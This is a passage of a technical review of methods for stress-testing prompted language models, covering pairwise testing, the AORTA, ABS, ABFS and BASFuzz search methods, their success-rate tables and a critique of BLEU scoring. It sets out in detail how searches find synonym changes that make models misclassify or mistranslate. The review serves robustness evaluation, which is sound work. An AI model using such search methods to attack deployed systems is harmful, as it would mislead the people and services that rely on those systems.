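AORTA and ABFS do not use demonstrations, so they do not show what happens when a developer changes the instruction and the demonstrations together. *Mind the instructions* (2023) covers interactions in prompt-based learning more generally. In the advICL experiments, the success rate on SST-2 changed greatly with the template, so the effect of changing the demonstrations may depend strongly on the text around them.

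Testing every combination soon requires many tests. Four input features with three versions each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Software testers often reduce this number with pairwise combinatorial testing, which selects a small set of tests so that every version of one feature appears at least once with every version of each other feature. In this example, nine tests are enough.

| Test | Instruction | Order of demonstrations | Layout | Test item |
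|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | A | Plain | Original |
| 2 | Original | B | Capitals | Typo |
| 3 | Original | C | Extra spaces | Synonym |
| 4 | Synonym | A | Capitals | Synonym |
| 5 | Synonym | B | Extra spaces | Original |
| 6 | Synonym | C | Plain | Typo |
| 7 | Paraphrase | A | Extra spaces | Typo |
| 8 | Paraphrase | B | Plain | Synonym |
| 9 | Paraphrase | C | Capitals | Original |

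For example, the paraphrased instruction appears with a typo in test 7, a synonym in test 8 and the original item in test 9. Each of the six pairs of features has nine combinations, and the table contains all 54 exactly once. On 200 items, the nine tests take 1,800 queries, while testing all 81 combinations of the four features would take 16,200.

This method suits a short list of changes that developers and users are likely to make, such as three candidate instructions before a release. Unlike ABFS, it does not search for the most harmful wording. It can also miss failures that require three changes at once, because the nine tests cover only 9 of the 27 combinations for any three of the features.

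Pairwise tests also do not identify the cause of a failure. If accuracy falls sharply in test 7, the cause could be the paraphrase, the extra spaces, the typo, or a combination of them. The nine results are too few to separate interactions from the effects of individual changes. To investigate a suspected pair, such as the paraphrase and the typo, the tester can keep the other two features fixed and run all four combinations of the original and changed versions.

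## Searching for a failing input

Pairwise tests use a short list of changes that the tester chose in advance. Finding harmful wordings that nobody thought of requires a search, a procedure that uses the model's answers so far to choose the next input. AORTA treats this as combinatorial optimisation, which means finding the best combination in a large but finite set. Its own search method, ABS, follows several promising inputs at once, while ABFS keeps a list of earlier inputs it can return to.

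### The number of possible inputs

The 20-word text described earlier, with ten synonyms for each word, has about 7 × 10²⁰ variants, but far fewer if the tester limits the number of replacements. For n changeable words with m substitutes each and at most k replacements, the number is

Σⱼ C(n, j) × mʲ, for j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j words out of n. With at most two replacements, the same 20 words give the original text, 200 texts with one replacement and 19,000 with two, or 19,201 in all. Adding ten changeable words from the instruction raises the total to 43,801. Of the 24,600 additional inputs, 20,000 have one replacement in each part, and only these can reveal a joint failure.

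On Llama-2-13b, ABFS took about two seconds per query for financial sentences. At that speed, testing all 43,801 inputs would take about 24 hours for a single item. Real items have more possible inputs. A film review and its instruction, for example, total about 100 words. With 25 synonyms per word, there would be about 3.1 million inputs with at most two replacements, and testing them at the same speed would take 72 days.

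A search tests only a few hundred of these inputs, so it cannot prove that a model is robust.

### The four modules

In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divided attacks on language models into four components: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. Until then, each attack had its own code, and researchers often tested attacks on different data and models, which made the results hard to compare. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from shared components. Eight of them, including TextFooler and PWWS, use a greedy search with a word importance ranking.

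AORTA has the same structure, but its input is the instruction joined to the test item.

| Module | What it decides | Choice in ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | How close an input is to a failure | The model's stated confidence in the correct label |
| Perturbation | Which changes the search may make | Synonyms from WordNet |
| Constraint | Which changes to rule out | No changes to stop words |
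| Search method | Which input to try next | Beam search with a variable width |

*RITFIS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) was an intermediate step, a framework for testing software built on large language models. According to the survey *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering* (2024), RITFIS adapted 17 methods made for earlier neural networks and tested them on several datasets. AORTA also contains 17 adapted methods and adds ABS as an eighteenth. The AORTA paper presents its framework as the first of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with RITFIS, developed by an overlapping group of researchers.

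The goal function in AORTA is the model's confidence in the correct label y, and the search tries to make it as low as possible:

minimise confidence(y | [P; x] + δ) over all δ in C

Here δ is a change anywhere in the instruction or the item. Xiao and colleagues write the formula as an average over the dataset, but their algorithm searches for a separate change for each item.

With more than two labels, the lowest confidence does not always mean the input closest to a failure. Suppose one change to a news item leaves the correct label at 0.40 and the next most likely label at 0.25, so the answer is still right. Another leaves the correct label at 0.45 but raises a wrong label to 0.50, so the answer is wrong. A search that looks only at the correct label would rate the first change as better. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) therefore also tried a goal function that compares the correct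 label with its strongest rival:

log p(correct label) − log p(most likely wrong label)

The choice of goal function made no difference in those experiments. But the models were BERT classifiers with two or three labels, and with two labels, both goal functions always rank the inputs in the same order. The result may not hold for the four topics in AG's News.

The perturbations in AORTA include synonyms, easily confused words, single-character changes, templates and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. Xiao and colleagues left out changes that suit only an instruction or only an item. The constraints include a limit on the share of changed words, a requirement to keep the part of speech and a blacklist of words. A tester could use the blacklist to stop the search from altering label names in the instruction.

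TextAttack also has a constraint that restricts changes to one part of a two-part input. It was originally designed for tasks in which the model compares two sentences. Adding a similar constraint to AORTA would allow the item-only and instruction-only searches that the published experiments lack, without changing the search method.

### Ranking the words

TextFooler and PWWS save queries by changing influential words first, an approach called word importance ranking. ABS masks each word, as PWWS does, and uses the drop in confidence, Δᵢ, to compute

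importance of word i = softmax(Δ)ᵢ × Δᵢ

The softmax factor does not affect the order of the words. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so each drop lies between −1 and 1, and in that range a larger drop always gives a larger product. The factor does matter in PWWS, because there it multiplies a different quantity, the largest drop caused by replacing the word with a synonym.

This kind of ranking measures how much the model relies on a word, not how much a synonym can disrupt its prediction. Deleting "profit" from a financial sentence may greatly lower the model's confidence, while replacing it with "earnings" changes nothing. The search would then use its first queries on substitutions that don't cause a failure.

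ABFS deletes words instead of masking them and uses the same importance formula as TextFooler. It also ranks the words again for every text it selects for further changes, while ABS ranks them only once, at the start. Ranking again accounts for earlier replacements, which may have made other words more or less influential, but each ranking takes about one query per word.

ABFS then adjusts the ranking with a history for each word:

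adjusted importance = S + (ΔS₁ + … + ΔSₖ) / k

S is the word's current importance, and the ΔS terms are up to five of the most recent changes recorded for it. If S is 0.10 and the recorded changes average 0.04, the adjusted importance is 0.14. According to Xiao and colleagues, averaging keeps one unusual reading from changing the order of the words. This could be useful when the model writes its confidence as text, since that number may vary for reasons unrelated to the word.

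### Greedy search and beam search

A plain greedy search scores every possible replacement in the current text, keeps the best and repeats. A ranked greedy search goes through the words in order of importance, which takes fewer queries per replacement. Both keep only one text at a time and stall if no further replacement lowers the model's confidence.

Beam search keeps the best b texts in each round, where b is the beam width. It tries replacements in all of them, pools the results and again keeps the best b. With a width of one, beam search is the same as greedy search. A wider beam is less likely to discard a useful text but takes more queries per round.

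ABS changes the width after each round according to how many texts in the beam have improved:

b = bₘᵢₙ + (bₘₐₓ − bₘᵢₙ) × (texts with lower confidence than their predecessors) / (texts in the beam)

Xiao and colleagues set the minimum width to 1 and the maximum to 6 in most experiments, and raised the maximum to as much as 10 for long texts or more robust models. With a range of 1 to 6, if three of five texts have improved, the next width is 1 + (6 − 1) × 3/5 = 4. The next width is 6 if all the texts have improved and 1 if none have.

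The AORTA paper argues that a search should get more queries when it is making progress. But its rule also narrows the beam to a single text when nothing is working, which is when alternatives would be most useful. The paper itself says that a search needs breadth to avoid getting stuck.

Backtracking partly makes up for this. ABS stores the text with the lowest confidence found so far. After each round, it compares the stored text with the worst one in the beam and puts the stored text back if its confidence is lower. ABS therefore keeps its best result even after a few bad rounds. But it stores only one text, so it cannot return to a less promising one that it dropped earlier.

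### Best-first search

A best-first search can return to many earlier texts. It stores them in a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the text with the best score, here the one that gives the model the lowest confidence in the correct label. The search tries replacements in that text, adds promising results to the queue and takes the next entry. When a series of changes stops lowering that confidence, the next entry may come from a much earlier stage.

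In this invented example, the instruction is "Judge the tone of this review as positive or negative", and the item is "a warm and touching film". Three words can change, each to one substitute: "tone" to "mood", "touching" to "moving" and "warm" to "tender". The word ranking puts them in that order. The model gives the wrong answer when its confidence in "positive" falls below 0.50.

| Text before the change | Replacement | Confidence in "positive" |
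|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.90 | "tone" to "mood" (instruction) | 0.74 |
| Original, 0.90 | "touching" to "moving" (item) | 0.66 |
| Original, 0.90 | "warm" to "tender" (item) | 0.84 |
| With "moving", 0.66 | "tone" to "mood" (instruction) | 0.78 |
| With "moving", 0.66 | "warm" to "tender" (item) | 0.76 |
| With "mood", 0.74 | "warm" to "tender" (item) | 0.45 |

A greedy search chooses "moving" because it gives the lowest confidence of any single replacement, 0.66. Both remaining replacements then raise the confidence, so the search stops at 0.66 without finding a failure.

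ABFS also continues from "moving" first, but it has saved the text with "mood" in its queue. When it finds no failure from "moving", it returns to the saved text and tries "tender". The confidence drops to 0.45, and the answer changes to "negative". This is a joint failure because the answer is still correct with only "mood" in the instruction or only "tender" in the item.

A beam search of width two would also find this failure, since it would keep both "moving" and "mood" after the first round. With a width of one, ABS's backtracking would not help, because it stores the text with "moving".

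The success of ABFS in the example depends on the order of the words. A standard best-first search saves every text it has not yet explored, but ABFS saves one only if its confidence is below the lowest so far. "Mood" came first, when the lowest was the original's 0.90, so ABFS saved it. If "touching" had come before "tone", the lowest would already have been 0.66, and ABFS would have discarded "mood" at 0.74. The queue would then have been empty after "moving", and the search would have ended without finding a failure. This filter keeps the queue short, but it also removes some branches that a standard best-first search would keep.

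The ABFS paper also states that best-first search finds an optimal solution if its scores meet a consistency condition. That guarantee applies to searches that score each input by the changes made so far plus an estimate of those still needed. ABFS orders its queue by confidence alone, so it may return a failing input with three replacements when another has only one.

Simulated annealing, which BASFuzz uses for translation, offers another way out of a stall by sometimes accepting a worse text.

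### Success rates

The experiments on ABS and ABFS used the same three classification datasets and the same five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the 15 combinations of dataset and model had 1,000 randomly chosen items, and Xiao and colleagues averaged three runs. The ABFS paper does not include ABS as a baseline, but the two methods can be compared directly because both papers give the same success rates for the five older methods. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for PWWS, ABS and ABFS in that order.

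| Model under test | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 96.8, 99.0, 99.0 | 44.2, 98.1, 43.4 | 49.5, 68.1, 51.6 |
| Llama-2-13b | 84.7, 96.4, 95.7 | 46.0, 74.6, 70.8 | 89.1, 94.4, 98.1 |
| Internlm2-20b | 70.6, 77.6, 78.5 | 54.0, 71.6, 70.7 | 81.5, 90.0, 83.8 |
| Yi-34b | 61.7, 63.8, 67.3 | 73.7, 76.0, 77.3 | 80.2, 84.4, 85.4 |
| Llama-2-70b | 83.2, 95.2, 85.6 | 56.5, 70.9, 55.2 | 51.0, 61.9, 49.9 |

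ABS did better than all five older methods in every setting, and by more than 5 points in ten of them. The AORTA paper reports an average success rate of 86.1% for ABS, but the 15 published rates average 81.5%. For PWWS, the stated average of 68.2% matches the table. ABS therefore leads PWWS by about 13 points on average, rather than the 18 points implied by the stated averages.

ABFS has a smaller lead. Its paper reports an average of 74.4%, close to the 74.1% calculated from the table and about 6 points above PWWS. Older methods beat ABFS in 4 of the 15 settings, including all three with Llama-2-70b. TextFooler beat it on financial sentences with that model, 88.9% to 85.6%, and PWWS beat it in the other three of those four settings by about one point each.

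Such small differences are weak evidence that one search is better than another. With 1,000 items, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the papers do not report the spread between the three runs. Some of ABFS's wins are also too small to be strong evidence, such as its 83.8% against TextFooler's 83.6% on film reviews with Internlm2-20b.

The abstract of the ABFS paper makes the difference look much larger because it compares ABFS with StressTest, the weakest of the five older methods on film reviews. On those reviews, ABFS had a success rate of 98.1% with Llama-2-13b, while StressTest had 13.3%. PWWS, the strongest older method, reached 89.1% on the same reviews and model, 9 points below ABFS.

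ABS had a higher success rate than ABFS in 9 of the 15 settings, although ABFS replaced a smaller share of the words in almost all of them. The largest gap by far was on AG's News with Mistral-7b, where ABS reached 98.064% and no other method exceeded 44.2%. ABFS has exactly the same 98.064% rate on film reviews with Llama-2-13b, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Excluding AG's News with Mistral-7b reduces ABS's average lead over ABFS from 7.3 points to 3.9.

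Text length explains at most part of the difference in success rates between datasets. Xiao and colleagues observe in the AORTA paper that success rates fall as texts get longer, and PWWS did have its lowest average, 54.9%, on news items, which are about 47 words long. But PWWS succeeded on only 70.3% of film reviews, compared with 79.4% of financial sentences, even though the reviews are slightly shorter. The datasets also differ in their labels and subjects.

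### Which parts of the search help

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to measure what it contributes. Both papers report ablations on Llama-2-13b.

| Search method | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 89.2% | 47.6% | 88.5% |
| Beam search with adaptive width | 92.4% | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| Beam search with backtracking | 94.2% | 66.5% | 91.8% |
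| ABS (both additions) | 96.4% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Greedy search | 84.7% | 46.0% | 89.1% |
| Greedy search with word history | 82.3% | 51.1% | 93.0% |
| Best-first search | 94.1% | 68.6% | 97.0% |
| ABFS (best-first with word history) | 95.7% | 70.8% | 98.1% |

Keeping several texts, as plain beam search does, made only a small difference by itself. Plain beam search did 4.6 points better than greedy search on financial sentences, 1.7 points better on news and slightly worse on film reviews. Backtracking helped much more, especially on news, where it added 19 points to plain beam search, while adaptive width added 5 points.

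In ABFS, Xiao and colleagues got most of the gain from best-first search, which raised the success rate on news items by 23 points over greedy search. Adding word history to best-first search raised the success rate by only 1 to 2 points more, but it cut the average time per failing case on news items from 2,126 to 1,409 seconds. Adding word history to greedy search lowered the success rate on financial sentences.

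The greedy results in the ABFS ablation are identical to those for PWWS, so Xiao and colleagues apparently used PWWS as the greedy version. PWWS also ranks the words differently, so the 23-point difference may reflect both the ranking and the search.

It is also unclear how often ABFS needed its queue, since many of its failing inputs had only one replaced word. ABFS finds such inputs at the start, while changing the original text. A ranked greedy search instead keeps its first replacement and tries the next word in the altered text, so it can miss a single harmful replacement further down the ranking if the earlier one offsets it. Much of the gain may therefore come from testing each word in the original text, and little from returning to earlier branches as in the invented example. Counting the failing inputs that ABFS reached after such a return would show how often the queue was needed.

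Given these results, a useful baseline would be a search that tries only single replacements, with the same synonyms and query limit as ABFS. *Don't Search for a Search Method* argues that simple heuristics are enough for attacks on text classifiers. If the simple search came close to ABFS, that claim would largely hold for prompted models too, at least on these datasets.

The source of the replacements made a larger difference than the search method. Xiao and colleagues ran ABFS with four kinds of change.

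| Change | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion, deletion or replacement of words | 11.2% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Random insertion, deletion or replacement of characters | 58.9% | 66.1% | 24.8% |
| Synonyms from GloVe word vectors | 93.4% | 68.2% | 77.4% |
| Synonyms from WordNet | 95.7% | 70.8% | 98.1% |

GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Its synonyms were nearly as effective as WordNet's on the first two datasets, but the search needed far more queries. For financial sentences, it took 1,940 queries per failing case with GloVe and 365 with WordNet.

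The low rates for random words are surprising, since a random word should disturb a text at least as much as a synonym. They are possibly low because the program offered few random changes for each word, while WordNet supplied up to 25 synonyms. The searches with random words took only 74 to 162 queries per failing case, which fits this explanation. If so, the comparison reflects the number of attempts as well as the kind of change.

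### Queries and time

The next table shows the average number of queries and seconds per failing case on Llama-2-13b. The greedy figures come from the ABFS paper.

| Search method | Financial Phrasebank | AG's News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 377 queries, 750 s | 459 queries, 1,541 s | 460 queries, 878 s |
| ABS | 358 queries, 626 s | 454 queries, 1,514 s | 450 queries, 994 s |
| ABFS | 365 queries, 728 s | 435 queries, 1,409 s | 442 queries, 554 s |

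On this model, ABS and ABFS needed at most about 5% fewer queries than greedy search. The reductions were larger in some other settings, where ABS needed up to 219 fewer queries than PWWS and ABFS needed up to 264 fewer. The AORTA abstract gives 219 as the average reduction, but the results section gives it as the largest, in a range that starts at 3.6.

The times are harder to compare. According to the AORTA paper, ABS was always faster than PWWS. But ABS took 994 seconds on film reviews, longer than the 878 seconds the ABFS paper reports for what appears to be PWWS. The researchers may have timed the methods in separate runs, and the load on the computer can affect the time even when the number of queries is the same.

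These averages also appear to leave out the searches that found nothing. With random word changes, ABFS succeeded on 1.5% of the film reviews and used an average of 74 queries per failing case. If that average included the unsuccessful searches, ABFS would have used only about 1.1 queries per review, too few even to rank the words.

Unsuccessful searches may use most of a tester's queries. Suppose a search finds failures for 550 of 1,000 items, using 435 queries on each, and stops after 2,000 queries on each of the other 450. The total is about 1.14 million queries, or 2,071 per failure found, which is almost five times the 435 obtained by counting only the successful searches.

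The limit of 2,000 queries per item in this example comes from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), which used it for evaluating models and allowed 200 when generating texts for training. Xiao and colleagues adjusted ABFS's limit to each model's responses, while the older methods kept the settings from their original papers. A method allowed more queries will usually find more failures, so part of the difference in success rates could come from the limits. A fairer test would give every method the same number of queries and report success rates at several limits, such as 100, 500 and 2,000.

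Storing the answers can reduce the number of queries, because a search often reaches the same text through different sequences of changes. In the invented example, changing "tone" and then "touching" gives the same text as changing them in the opposite order. Morris and colleagues found that storing answers made one genetic algorithm five times as fast. Stored answers are less reliable for a language model than for a classifier, because a language model may answer the same query differently the second time.

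### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed texts, combines parts of the more successful ones and makes further changes. Like the particle swarm in LEAP, it explores several regions of the search space at once. Such methods were already slow on classifiers. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, some of these searches took more than four days for 1,000 items, or about six minutes each, so Morris and colleagues tested only 100.

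A rough calculation shows how a genetic algorithm could take the 500 minutes per case that Xiao and colleagues reported for prompted models. One such algorithm in TextAttack has a population of 60 texts, runs for up to 20 rounds and considers up to eight substitutes for a word. If it tries eight substitutes for every text in each round, it makes 60 × 20 × 8 = 9,600 queries. At 3.2 seconds per query, ABFS's average for news items on Llama-2-13b, this takes about 512 minutes. Testing 1,000 items one after another would take almost a year.

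Xiao and colleagues therefore had good reason to leave these methods out of the comparison. An evolutionary search might take less time if it varied a few features of the input instead of individual words. But because the experiments included no population searches, nobody knows how many failures ABS and ABFS missed. Running a genetic algorithm on 20 items for which ABFS found no failure would give a first estimate. At 500 minutes per item, this would take about a week on one machine and less on several. If the algorithm found failures for half of them, the items that pass ABFS would be much less robust than they appear.

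## Testing translation and other free-text output

ABS and ABFS look for changes that lower the model's stated confidence in the correct label. Translation has no single correct label, because most sentences can be translated correctly in many ways. BASFuzz, the joint test of translation software, instead compares each output with a reference translation written by a person and searches for changes to the input that make the two less alike. Xiao and colleagues measured this similarity with BLEU, a score from 2002 that counts shared sequences of words.

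### How BLEU works

BLEU combines four precisions with a penalty for short outputs:

BLEU = BP × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

Pₙ is the share of the n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a word does not raise the score. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. For example, a 6-word output with a 9-word reference has a penalty of 0.61.

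Suppose the reference is "The tenant may end the contract on certain conditions". The table shows scores for three invented translations of the same length, ignoring capitals and commas.

| Output | P₁, P₂, P₃, P₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant must end the contract on certain conditions | 8/9, 6/8, 4/7, 3/6 | 0.66 |
| Under certain conditions, the tenant can end the contract | 7/9, 4/8, 1/7, 0/6 | 0 |
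| Under some circumstances, the renter can terminate the agreement | 2/9, 0/8, 0/7, 0/6 | 0 |

BASFuzz counts a translation as a failure when its BLEU score is below 0.2. By that rule, the two correct translations fail, while the one that turns a permission into an obligation passes easily. Xiao and colleagues motivate their method with this kind of mistranslation in a German contract.

The second translation scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and one zero makes the product zero. Many programs avoid this by smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small number. With a common version that counts the missing match as half a match, the second translation scores 0.26 and passes. The BASFuzz formula has no smoothing, and neither does TextAttack's code for an earlier BLEU-based test. Xiao and colleagues may still have used smoothing in their program. For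 short sentences, whether a translation counts as a failure can depend on smoothing.

### The search step by step

BASFuzz joins the instruction and the source sentence into one text, as AORTA does. A typical instruction is "Please translate the following German sentence into English:". BASFuzz does not change stop words such as "the" and "into". If each word has ten substitutes, excluding 8 words of a 20-word text divides the number of possible variants by about 214 million.

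For each remaining word, the program looks up substitutes in the Open Multilingual Wordnet, which links dictionaries of word meanings in dozens of languages. The substitutes include synonyms ("render" for "translate"), near-synonyms ("issue" for "error"), and broader or narrower terms ("transport" or "car" for "vehicle"). An embedding model based on Gemma 2 turns the word and its substitutes into vectors, and the program keeps the ten substitutes with the highest cosine similarity to the word. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, the model receives each word on its own, so the vectors cannot reflect which meaning the word has in the sentence, although they say the method accounts for context.

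The program then masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the BLEU score falls. It works through them in that order, one per round, trying every substitute for the word in each text in the beam, the small set of texts the search is following. With two texts in the beam, this gives 20 candidates.

Simulated annealing decides which candidates stay in the running. It is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it can leave a dead end, and it does so less often as a number called the temperature falls. BASFuzz accepts every candidate with a lower BLEU score than the original input. It accepts any other candidate with probability

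p = exp(−(candidate's BLEU − original's BLEU) / T)

where T is the temperature. After t rounds, T = 1 / (1 + 0.3 × ln(1 + t)).

Next, the program sets the width b of the new beam from the entropy H of the accepted candidates' scores:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is candidate j's share of the total BLEU score

new b = max(2, min(6, b × (1 + H/6), b + 1))

Finally, the program usually carries the best text found so far into the next beam, a step called elitism. The probability of keeping it is 0.9 + 0.1 × p*, where p* is the best text's share of the total weight and each text has weight exp(−BLEU). The program fills the other places by drawing candidates at random with similar weights. It stops once it has found a candidate that scores below 0.2 or has used every word in the ranking.

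### One round with numbers

Suppose the original input has a BLEU score of 0.45 and a text found in the first round scores 0.30. The temperature is now 0.83. To keep the example short, the second round produces only three candidates, all from that text. The last column shows the result of the usual annealing rule, which compares a candidate with the current text.

| Candidate | BLEU | Chance of acceptance in BASFuzz | Chance under the usual rule |
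|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.40 | 100% | 89% |
| C | 0.50 | 94% | 79% |

If the program accepts all three, the entropy is 1.06. With a current width of 2, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 1.06/6) = 2.35. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they round the width, so suppose it stays at 2. A is the best text so far and has a 94% chance of being kept. If it is, the program draws the other text from B and C. B has only a 52% chance of being drawn, although its score is a fifth lower than C's. No candidate scores below 0.2, so the search moves on to the next word.

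Because the rule compares each candidate with the original input, it always accepts B, even though B undoes most of the progress made in the first round. Xiao and colleagues may have chosen a fixed point of comparison because a beam contains several current texts, but the program could compare each candidate with the text it came from. The rule also rejects very few candidates. After 20 rounds, it would still have an 83% chance of accepting a candidate that scores 0.1 above the original.

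The width formula has two problems. First, it can never narrow the beam, because entropy cannot be negative and so no term in the formula is smaller than the current width. The width, b, drops only when the program keeps the best text, which takes up one place and lowers b by one. Second, the beam can grow in at most one round in ten on average. The formula adds at most one per round, which at best replaces the place taken by the best text, so the beam can grow only in rounds where the program does not keep that text.

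Entropy is also the wrong measure for setting the beam width. Xiao and colleagues want a wide beam when the candidates differ, but the entropy of the candidates' scores is highest when all the scores are equal. The scores of twenty candidates have an entropy of 3.00 if all are 0.3, and 2.94 if ten are 0.2 and ten are 0.4.

According to its printed formulas, BASFuzz mostly follows the best text it has found, along with a few others chosen almost at random. The released program may work differently.

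### Success rates on translation

Xiao and colleagues took Czech, German and Russian sentences from WMT16, the 2016 data from an annual machine translation competition, and had five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters translate them into English. They used 1,000 randomly chosen sentences for each model and language, and averaged the results over six runs.

They compared BASFuzz with six other methods. ABS and ABFS came from their earlier work, and they built GreedyFuzz, a plain greedy search, for the comparison. MORPHEUS, which changes word inflections, and Seq2Sick date from 2020, and VFA dates from 2024. The table shows percentage success rates for BASFuzz, MORPHEUS and ABS, in that order.

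| Model under test | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68.6, 65.9, 62.2 | 77.4, 74.2, 73.2 | 70.5, 70.5, 64.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 64.6, 54.9, 41.9 | 72.7, 62.3, 46.5 | 69.9, 67.7, 60.6 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 88.6, 87.1, 69.8 | 87.8, 70.7, 75.3 | 85.1, 77.4, 55.9 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 75.4, 73.9, 54.9 | 80.2, 72.1, 61.2 | 65.9, 59.5, 51.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.5, 76.3, 71.0 | 90.3, 86.8, 84.5 | 89.1, 86.1, 70.7 |

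The "testing effectiveness of 90.335%" in the abstract is the highest of BASFuzz's 15 results, for German with Llama-3-70B. Its average is 77.7%, compared with 72.4% for MORPHEUS. The introduction also contrasts BASFuzz's 89.1% with VFA's 58.0%, both for Russian with Llama-3-70B. VFA came fifth of the seven methods in that test, and MORPHEUS reached 86.1%.

BASFuzz has a clearer advantage in how few words it changes. It replaced an average of 3.7% of the words, while MORPHEUS replaced 17.4%. It was also faster. The reported savings imply an average of about 444 seconds per failing case, compared with about 2,600 for MORPHEUS and 600 for ABS.

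Its texts averaged 12.5 grammatical errors each, the fewest of any method, according to an automatic checker. That is still a lot for an instruction and a sentence with one or two replaced words, but the inputs mix English with another language, so the checker may have flagged many correct foreign words.

### Items near the threshold

A success should mean that a change to the input damaged a good translation. Readers cannot check this because Xiao and colleagues do not report the BLEU score of each translation before the search. They also do not say whether they excluded sentences whose translations already scored below 0.2. TextAttack allows a test to skip such sentences by default, but nothing in the paper shows that BASFuzz does the same.

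The results for GreedyFuzz are some indirect evidence that the researchers excluded sentences that already failed. Its success rates on translation were between 2.3% and 8.6%. If the researchers had counted these sentences as successes, every method's rate would have included them, so they could have made up only a few per cent of the total. They were probably more common than that, because good translations often score below 0.2, as the contract example shows.

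Excluding them still leaves sentences just above the threshold. Suppose a 20-word translation and its 20-word reference share one run of five words, two pairs of neighbouring words and three single words. The BLEU score is 0.25. If the first word of the run changes to a synonym in the translation, the score drops to 0.18 and the search reports a failure.

A changed output may even be correct. In classification, replacing a word in the item with a synonym should not change the label, but in translation, a change to the source text can change the correct output. If BASFuzz replaces the German word for "vehicle" with the word for "car", a faithful translation uses "car" while the reference still has "vehicle", so the model loses points for an accurate translation.

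Memorised translations could make the changes look more damaging than they are. The WMT16 data had been public for years when developers trained these models. A model that had seen a sentence with its reference translation might reproduce that translation for the original input, then word its translation of a changed input differently and score much lower.

A tester can reduce these problems by recording the original score and counting a case as a failure only if its final score is low and has dropped by a minimum amount, such as 0.2. The tester should also update the reference for each failing case to match the changed source.

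### Which parts of BASFuzz help

The researchers tested versions of BASFuzz on Phi-4, first with parts of the search removed and then with other sources of substitutes.

| Version | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 54.7% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| Beam search with annealing | 57.7% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| Beam search with entropy-based width | 56.7% | 65.7% | 63.3% |
| WordNet synonyms | 52.0% | 64.2% | 59.9% |
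| GloVe synonyms | 61.2% | 68.0% | 63.1% |
| Multilingual network without the embedding model | 58.8% | 70.7% | 64.2% |
| BASFuzz (complete) | 64.6% | 72.7% | 69.9% |

Annealing alone improved plain beam search by 3 to 5 points, and entropy-based width alone improved it by 1 to 2. The complete search improved it by 8 to 10 points, more than the two gains combined. The difference is hard to explain from the formulas, which give both parts little influence. Elitism, which Xiao and colleagues did not test separately, could account for some of it.

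GreedyFuzz's results are a poor measure of how much a beam helps, because something other than the search method probably held it back. On Phi-4, it succeeded on at most 4.0% of the sentences, while plain beam search reached at least 54.7%. But in the AORTA and ABFS experiments, greedy and plain beam search were within five points of each other. GreedyFuzz was also weak on classification. On AG's News with Yi-1.5-34B, its success rate was 2.2%, compared with 75.3% for PWWS, which is also a greedy search.

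Xiao and colleagues describe traditional WordNet resources as limited to English. If the WordNet version used only the English resource, it could not have changed any Russian words, and its 59.9% success rate on the Russian sentences would have come entirely from changes to the English instruction.

That instruction has only about six words the search may change, and they include the names of both languages. Replacing "English" with a broader or narrower term could make the model write in another language or dialect. The BLEU score would then fall sharply, even though the model had followed the new instruction. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many failing cases changed the instruction, the source or both. A tester could find out by restoring each part in turn, and could prevent the problem by protecting the language names from changes.

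### Transfer and classification

Xiao and colleagues also took failing inputs found on one model and ran them on another. The table compares how often these inputs also failed on the second model with how often a direct search on that model succeeded.

| Language | Phi-4 to Llama-3-70B | Direct on Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B to Phi-4 | Direct on Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 90.0% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
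| German | 83.9% | 90.3% | 50.7% | 72.7% |
| Russian | 87.4% | 89.1% | 49.1% | 69.9% |

For Czech, inputs made for Phi-4 succeeded more often on Llama-3-70B than inputs made for Llama-3-70B itself. But the two rates cover different sentences. A direct search runs on the whole sample, while only sentences that have already failed on one model are tried on the other. Those sentences are probably harder to translate or have an unusual reference.

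Some of the sentences may have scored below 0.2 on the second model even without being changed. Running that model on the original sentences would show how many, but Xiao and colleagues do not report doing this. The high transfer rates are therefore weak evidence that the models share faults.

BASFuzz can also test classifiers, with the label's confidence score in place of BLEU. On Financial Phrasebank, AG's News and MR, with the same five models, its average success rate was 78.3%. The published results average 73.3% for ABS, 71.2% for ABFS and 67.9% for TextFooler. BASFuzz had the highest rate in all 15 settings and changed only 1.1% of the words on average. These results avoid the problems with BLEU, so they are better evidence for the search method than the translation results are.

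### Other ways to score a translation

Researchers in machine translation have long looked for better ways to score translations. The report on the 2022 WMT metrics competition, cited in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), is subtitled "Stop using BLEU". The main alternatives to BLEU differ in what they compare.

| Score | What it compares | Needs a reference |
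|---|---|---|
| chrF | Sequences of characters | Yes |
| BERTScore | Words, by the similarity of their vectors in context | Yes |
| COMET-22 | Source, output and reference, using a network trained on human ratings | Yes |
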